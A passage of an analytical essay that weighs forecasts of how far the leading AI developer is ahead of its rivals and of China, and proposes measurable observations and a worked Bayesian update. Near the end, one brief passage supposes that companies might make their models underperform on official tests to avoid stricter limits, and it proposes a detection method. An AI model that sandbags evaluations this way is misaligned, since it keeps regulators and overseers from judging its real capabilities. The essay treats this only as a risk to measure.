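The replacement effect is probably weak at the AI frontier. OpenAI had a model ready to match Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days, so neither company can expect to keep earning from an old model if it stops improving. Each has strong reasons to preempt the other. A developer far behind may have less reason to try than one close to the front, since a model that only matches last year's earns little. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading.

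The most important difference between disk drives and AI here is that a better drive didn't help its maker design the next one, so a leader that innovated less soon lost its advantage. An AI developer that is complacent about its products can still gain from using the best model to do its research.

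## Forecasts of the lead and the observations that would test them

Simulations can show what makes a lead grow, but the size of the lead is an input. Forecasters have mostly estimated it by judgment, and most of them sell AI models, invest in AI companies or campaign for a policy that depends on the estimate.

### Whether one company would lead

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, tells a detailed story of how AI might overtake people at every task. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025 and stays ahead because its models help with its research. By early 2026 it improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI, and faster than its competitors do. In January 2027 it is still training a stronger model, Agent-2, which it decides not to release yet.

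Eli Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), he recalled that OpenAI was probably ahead when the AI 2027 team began writing in early 2024, so the natural forecast was that one company would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of leaders would have meant changing the whole story. Lifland thinks they could have predicted this, because OpenAI had led mainly by being the first to use so much compute. If they had guessed that compute would not stay concentrated, they should have expected a close race.

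The assumption about competitors can now be checked, and it was wrong. Some were closer to the leader than assumed, and others were further behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the ECI record on 18 November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were less than a point apart, while Meta was 19.5 months behind. The mechanism hasn't worked as the story described either. AI seems to have sped up research at Anthropic, but OpenAI's models have improved about as quickly.

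That doesn't rule out a single leader later, since the largest effects of automated research in the story come in 2027. Lifland also pointed out that a government could make a close race one-sided. If it used one company's models for everything and did what that company's chief executive wanted, the company could probably crush its competitors even if their models were nearly as good.

AI 2027 was written by people who want AI development to go more slowly, and a story with one leader makes that look easier. In the more hopeful of its two endings, OpenBrain uses a lead of a few months to make its models safer.

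FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, from early that year, ranks five American developers and predicts which one will lead at the end of the year.

| Developer | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Automation of research | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
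| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but FutureSearch picked Anthropic because it considered talent and automation more important than the other columns. Anthropic ranks above Google only if those two each count at least 1.75 times as much as each of the others.

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the pick looks right or nearly right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index and is roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra on the ECI. But even a correct pick doesn't show whether the winner is a week or a year ahead. FutureSearch helped write *AI 2027*'s forecast of when very capable AI would arrive, so it is not an independent check on that project. As a forecasting business, it has a reputation to protect but no obvious stake in which developer wins.

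### America's lead over China

*AI 2027* was more accurate about China. It put the leading Chinese developer about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. That July, Kimi K3 was about five months behind the best public models on the ECI, and the gap was probably a little larger if unreleased models are counted. On private tests, open-weight models trailed by eight to ten months, so if those tests are the better measure, the forecast put China too close to the lead.

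AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Why America Wins*, explains why the group's story keeps China three to six months behind through 2028. The United States had about five times as many advanced chips as China, but they were spread across many companies. The group expected China to start pooling its chips in 2026, until a single Chinese project had 10% of the world's AI compute and the leading American company had 15% to 20%. It also expected companies to keep learning each other's algorithms by hiring each other's researchers and studying each other's models.

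China's lag has so far stayed within or close to that range, but not for the reason given in the forecast. In 2026, Chinese developers were still competing with one another instead of pooling their chips. The forecast put the American leader's compute at no more than twice its Chinese rival's, but OpenAI reportedly has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. If the lag is still only about as long as predicted, either chips matter less than the forecast assumed or ideas leak faster.

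In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at four to eight months, a range that overlaps heavily with the earlier one. It thought China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers would have no new American models to distill or algorithms to copy. Both figures are judgments, and Gan's use of them doesn't make them any better supported.

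The group campaigns for limits on the speed of AI development, and a one-year lead makes it easier to recommend that America slow down first. It also has an argument that doesn't depend on the exact size of the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign government's hackers, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Slowing down while improving security could leave America with a larger lead when it matters most.

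Anthropic gave the largest figure in May 2026, writing that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. For that to happen, the American government would have to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centers, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and deter distillation. Anthropic reasons that an advantage in compute leads to better algorithms, and that AI researchers will strengthen this effect. If the government does nothing, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind in 2028.

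The condition has not yet been met, so nobody can score the forecast. The arithmetic makes the lower end much more plausible than the upper. Suppose China was five months behind in July 2026. To be 12 months behind in July 2028, its developers would have to cover only 17 months' worth of American progress in those 24 months. To be 24 months behind, they would have to cover only five, which means coming close to a standstill. (Starting from the longer lag on private tests, they would have to cover about nine.)

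A lasting lead of that size also requires slower diffusion than Gan's illustrative rate of 10.6% a month. While the leader keeps up its speed, a follower's lag can't settle above 1/δ months, where δ is the monthly diffusion rate. A permanent 12-month lag therefore requires a rate of 8.3% or less, and a 24-month lag requires 4.2% or less.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, which would hold back its cheapest competitors and make its own models harder to copy. It also has a safety argument for them, since it says that a race with Chinese companies close behind pushes companies to release models without enough testing. A reader can accept that argument and still doubt the forecast.

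The 2025 State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. The State of AI Report later counted its prediction as a hit because Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development leaderboard in July 2026, while acknowledging that the model did not lead overall. But the forecast failed by the standard on an earlier State of AI Report page about the prediction, which said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and required broad capability and a lead that survived routine updates.

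Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, discloses investing in AI companies since 2013, so the forecaster has a financial interest in the industry as well as a record to defend. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, which is respectable but far from perfect. Regrading one hit as a miss would lower the share of full hits only from 48% to 46%.

### Six observations to follow

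Forecasts of the lead in months are hard to compare because forecasters have different leaders, followers and tests in mind. Deciding in advance what each outcome should look like is more useful. In the table, "outsiders" are developers outside the leading group.

| Observation | One firm pulls away | A small group pulls away | The field stays close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag on unchanged private tests | Grows for everyone, including the nearest rival | Stays short within the group and grows for outsiders | Rises and falls within a steady range for everyone |
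| Changes of leader | Stop | Continue among the same few companies | Continue, and may include a newcomer |
| New entrants to the leading group | None, and members drop out | None | Some join and some leave |
| Time to reproduce a new method | Grows for everyone | Stays short within the group and grows for outsiders | Stays short for most developers |
| Followers' research speed, compared with the leader's | Falls for everyone | Holds up within the group and falls for outsiders | Holds up or rises |
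| Delay between internal and public models | Grows at the leader | Could go either way | Stays short |

**Calendar lag** is the most useful of the six, provided the tests stay the same. Artificial Analysis changed its index three times in the autumn of 2026, so its older scores can't show a trend. Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis or a government institute could keep one set of private questions and run every new model on it. The questions would have to be hard enough to remain useful for years. Leaks and faulty hosting can distort the results, and a tester who sees only public models will miss any lead a company has in unreleased models.

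Changes of leader are easy to count, but a small number of them is weak evidence. If two companies are equally likely to set each new record, there is a one in eight chance that the same company will set the next four. With three equally likely companies, the chance is one in 27. The company that releases models most often will set more records than its rivals, even if its methods are no better. And when two models' scores are within the margin of error, a small revision to the scores can change the leader without any change in the models.

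The number of **new entrants** depends on how close to the leader a developer must be to count. Stanford HAI counted six developers in Arena's top tier in March 2026, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. DeepSeek was 79 points below Anthropic, a gap at which the leader would win 61% of votes between the two. On the ECI, only three companies set records between GPT-4 and the summer of 2026. Developers can also fall out of the top group. xAI was second on Arena in March but had no model in the top ten by November. Leaderboard operators could decide in advance what counts as joining the frontier, such as staying within three months of it for a year, and apply that rule to every developer.

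**The time to reproduce a method** would be the most direct measure of diffusion, if anyone could observe it. DeepSeek came close to o1 in about four months, but it may already have been working on the same idea. Successful copies also get more attention than failed ones, and methods that their inventors never reveal aren't counted. An outside auditor with access to several companies could compare when each first used the same technique. Researchers without that access can only record when one company's models gain an ability and when another's match it.

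**Followers' research speed** is harder still to measure, because it is difficult to tell how much of a company's progress comes from its own research and how much from copying. A long pause by the leader would help to separate the two. In the invented starting case used earlier, the follower gains 1.25 points a month while the leader keeps moving. Six months after the leader stops, the follower gains only about 0.6 points a month, because there is less left to copy. A follower that had relied on its own research would hardly slow down. OpenAI's two-week interruption in July was much too short to show this difference. Auditors with the access that METR has had at Anthropic could look at experiments directly, but no Chinese developer is known to have given outsiders such access.

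Lifland told AXRP that **the delay before release** is more likely to be short in a close race. But a long delay doesn't prove that one company is far ahead. Companies also hold models back for safety, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or because they lack the chips to serve customers. The start of the delay is hard to date, since companies keep training a model while their staff use it. Only the company, its auditors or a whistleblower can supply that date.

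Regulation could make this last measure useless. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The public would then often get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, regardless of how close the race was. Companies might also make their models do badly on official tests to avoid stricter limits. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and checking whether its score jumps.

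### How far a widening gap should change a reader's mind

Even in a balanced race, the gap between the leader and the best outsider will often widen over a six-week period. FutureSearch puts the industry's release cadence at two to six weeks, so the leading group will usually have improved in that time. Moonshot took about three months between its main releases in the first half of 2026, and a follower on that schedule will release no new model in about half of all six-week periods.

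An example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. A reader starts with a 10% chance that one firm is pulling away, a 40% chance that a small group is, and a 50% chance that the field is staying close. The best outsider releases a model every three months. Each release has a 50% chance of returning the gap to its old size if the field is staying close, but a 10% chance if one firm or a small group is pulling away.

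1. **Work out how likely the observation is under each outcome.** If the field is staying close, the gap will be wider after six weeks in the half of cases with no release, and in half of the remaining cases, which makes 75%. If one firm or a small group is pulling away, it will be wider in 95% of cases.
2. **Multiply each starting probability by that likelihood.** This gives 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 for one firm, 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 for a small group and 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 for a close field.
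3. **Divide each result by their total, 0.85**, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

The chance that the field is staying close falls only from 50% to 44%. The six-point widening on the Artificial Analysis index between late October and early December 2026 warrants a change of about this size, because it lasted just under six weeks.

If the gap stays wide for a year, four releases in a row will have failed to close it. The chance of that is about 6% (0.5⁴) in a close field and about 66% (0.9⁴) if one firm or a small group is pulling away. The year includes the first six weeks, so an update on the full year should start from the original probabilities to avoid counting those weeks twice.

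| Outcome (all probabilities invented) | At the start | Gap wider after six weeks | Gap still wide after a year | Still wide after a year, and the lead has changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm pulls away | 10% | 11% | 18% | 5% |
| A small group pulls away | 40% | 45% | 73% | 85% |
| The field stays close | 50% | 44% | 9% | 10% |

Readers who start with different probabilities can use the same evidence. If the lead widens for six weeks, the odds that somebody is pulling away are multiplied by about 1.3, and if it widens for a year, by about 10.5. A reader who started at 20% would move to 24% after six weeks and 72% after a year.

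The gap between the leader and outsiders can't show whether one firm or a small group is pulling away, because it is expected to widen equally in either case. The small group therefore stays four times as likely as the single firm in the first three columns. The last column adds a second observation, that the lead changed hands during the year. A single firm that is pulling away might still lose first place by withholding its best model, so the assumed chance of a change is 20% in that case and 90% otherwise.

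The result after a year also assumes that the four releases succeed or fail independently. A single problem, such as a temporary chip shortage, could hold back all four. If that possibility raised the chance of a year-long gap in a close field from 6% to 25%, the probability that the field is close would be 28% after such a gap, not 9%.
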